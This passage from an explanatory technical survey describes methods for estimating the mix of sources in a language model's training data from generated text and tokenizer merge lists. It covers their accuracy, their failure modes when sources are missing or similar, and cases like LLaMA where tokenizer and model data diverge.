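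Most of the accuracy in these scores comes from the classifier rather than the correction. Without the correction, the score fell from 95.1 to 93.4 per cent for LLaMA-7B and from 30.4 to 26.5 per cent for StarCoder.

A high score is also easy to reach when one source dominates. In a further test on OLMo-2, whose data are 95.5 per cent web pages, the method scored 89.2 per cent, but guessing "all web pages" would have scored 95.5. For the later OLMo-3, the method beat that guess by 86.4 to 76.9 per cent, but its estimates for smaller sources were poor. It estimated Wikipedia's share of the data at 8.3 per cent when the true figure was 0.04, and that of books at 3.4 per cent when the true figure was 12.6.

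The score also depends on the prompts. The tests above used neutral prompts. With prompts for explanatory text, the score for OLMo-1B fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

### Data Proportion Detection

A model may not generate each source exactly as often as it saw it in training. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, propose a formula to correct for this. It relies on a data mixing law, an equation that other researchers had fitted to predict a model's loss on source $i$ from the training proportions $\alpha_j$:

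$$L_i\approx a_i+b_i\exp\Bigl(\sum_j t_{ij}\alpha_j\Bigr),$$

where $a_i$, $b_i$ and $t_{ij}$ are constants. Liang and colleagues argue that source $i$'s share of the generated text is $\gamma_i=\exp(-L_i)$. Combining the two equations gives

$$\sum_j t_{ij}\alpha_j=\log\frac{-\log\gamma_i-a_i}{b_i}.$$

The right-hand side uses only measured shares and known constants, so the analyst can find the proportions by solving a set of linear equations.

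The argument for $\gamma_i=\exp(-L_i)$ is wrong. The chance of generating some text from a source is the sum of the probabilities of the texts in that source, but the argument uses their average. If a source consists of 1,000 equally common sentences and the model generates each with probability 0.0005, the source's share of the output is one half, but the average probability is 0.0005. The argument also replaces the average of $\exp(-\text{loss})$ with $\exp(-\text{average loss})$, and these are equal only if every text has the same loss.

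Nobody had measured the formula's constants for a large language model, so Liang and colleagues used the uncorrected shares as their estimate. They generated 100,000 texts with MAP-NEO 7B, a model with a published mixture. The estimated shares for Common Crawl and code were about right, but those for the other sources were not. They attribute the errors to the classifier and to the poor quality of some generated texts, which were fragments of web page markup. Chen and colleagues consider both this method and the tokenizer method still significantly limited in accuracy and practical use.

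### When a source is missing from the list

An analyst may not think of every source. Suppose a tokenizer's training data were 60 per cent English and 40 per cent Spanish, and that Spanish has one "th" and 15 "qu" per unit of text. The mixture then has 7.2 "qu" and 6.4 "th" per unit, so the tokenizer merges "qu" first. An analyst who lists only English and French would conclude that at most 50 per cent of the text was English. The analyst could not detect the mistake from this merge, because a mixture of English and French can explain it without any allowance.

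Later merges would probably reveal a problem, because they would include pairs that are common in Spanish but rare in English and French. The linear program would then need large allowances. These are only a warning, since a poor match between the samples and the training text also produces large allowances.

Hayase and colleagues tested how an incomplete list affects the estimates by leaving out between 1 and 50 of the 112 languages. The estimates for the remaining languages got worse as the missing share grew, but they stayed much better than random guesses.

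Methods based on generated text have the same weakness. A classifier must divide every text among the sources it was trained on, so it assigns text from an unlisted source to whichever listed ones look most similar. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot discover a new source. A blind alternative would be to fit a topic model to the generated texts. These do provide many rows, but the model's topics might not match the developer's sources.

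These methods can detect a source if the analyst includes it in the list of candidate sources. Luo and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on data in which toxic text made up 5, 10 or 20 per cent. When the list included toxic text, they estimated its share at 7.9, 12.0 and 22.7 per cent, respectively.

Listing too many sources does less harm if the extra ones are distinctive. When Mansour and Heckel applied their seven-source classifier to text from the model trained on only four, it assigned almost none of it to two of the absent sources, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. But it assigned some to the third, C4, because C4 consists of filtered pages from Common Crawl, which was in the training data.

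### When two sources resemble each other

If two sources have identical statistics, the data determine only their combined share. The data do determine each share when the statistics are merely similar, but small errors can change the estimates greatly. Suppose that the classifier's average output is (0.52, 0.48) for one source and (0.48, 0.52) for the other. An average of (0.50, 0.50) for the generated texts implies equal shares, while (0.51, 0.49) implies 75 and 25 per cent, so an error of 0.01 in the average output moves the estimated shares by 25 percentage points.

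C4 and Common Crawl, which together made up 82 per cent of LLaMA's training set, cause this problem in practice. When Luo and colleagues listed them separately, the score for LLaMA-7B fell from 95 to 42 per cent. Merging them restores the score, but the analyst then learns nothing about how the developer divided the data between them.

The classifier also confuses similar programming languages in StarCoder's data, such as C and C++. The estimated shares of the 87 languages were almost unrelated to the true ones ($R^2=0.01$). The tokenizer method did far better on mixtures of 30 programming languages, with a typical error of 0.1 points. It helped that the method had samples from the same collection as the training text, but its signal is also more precise. Merge order depends on exact counts over the tokenizer's whole training set, while the generated-text methods depend on how closely a model's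 output matches its training data and how accurately a classifier labels each text.

### When the tokenizer and the model have different training data

Developers can train a tokenizer on data different from the model's, or reuse an old tokenizer. GPT-4 uses GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and both OLMo and Pythia use GPT-NeoX's. Llama 3's tokenizer consists of GPT-3.5's 100,000 merges and 27,744 new ones, which reflect what Meta wanted to add to the vocabulary. Hayase and colleagues estimate that 48.5 per cent of the text used to learn the new merges was in languages other than English. Meta reported only that such text made up more than 5 per cent of the model's training data.

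The first LLaMA had its own tokenizer, but the estimate for it differs greatly from the mixture that Meta reported for the model:

| Source | Reported for the model (%) | Estimated for the tokenizer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 82 | 11.3 |
| Books | 4.5 | 23.1 |
| Wikipedia | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Scientific papers | 2.5 | 8.0 |

The estimates in the table cover only English text. Code and other languages make up most of the remaining 51 per cent.

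Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on a separate mixture with more books, and an error in the estimate is a less likely explanation. Although LLaMA's tokenizer is character-based, the test of such tokenizers found a typical error of about one point, and the error here would have to be 70. The samples of English text also came from RedPajama, an open re-creation of LLaMA's training data, so they should have matched the model's sources unusually well. Luo and colleagues' estimate for LLaMA-7B, which used generated text, also agrees with Meta's report, scoring 95 per cent against it, compared with 82 for a guess of "all web pages".

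Generated text is therefore the more direct evidence of a model's own training data, but it works best for models that haven't been further trained as assistants. Mansour and Heckel found that an assistant given a single random token tends to reply with a greeting and an offer of help. Luo and colleagues also warn that assistant training may shift the proportions of sources in the text a model generates. Assistant training doesn't change the tokenizer's merge list, so the list can still be used, but only as evidence about the tokenizer's own training data.
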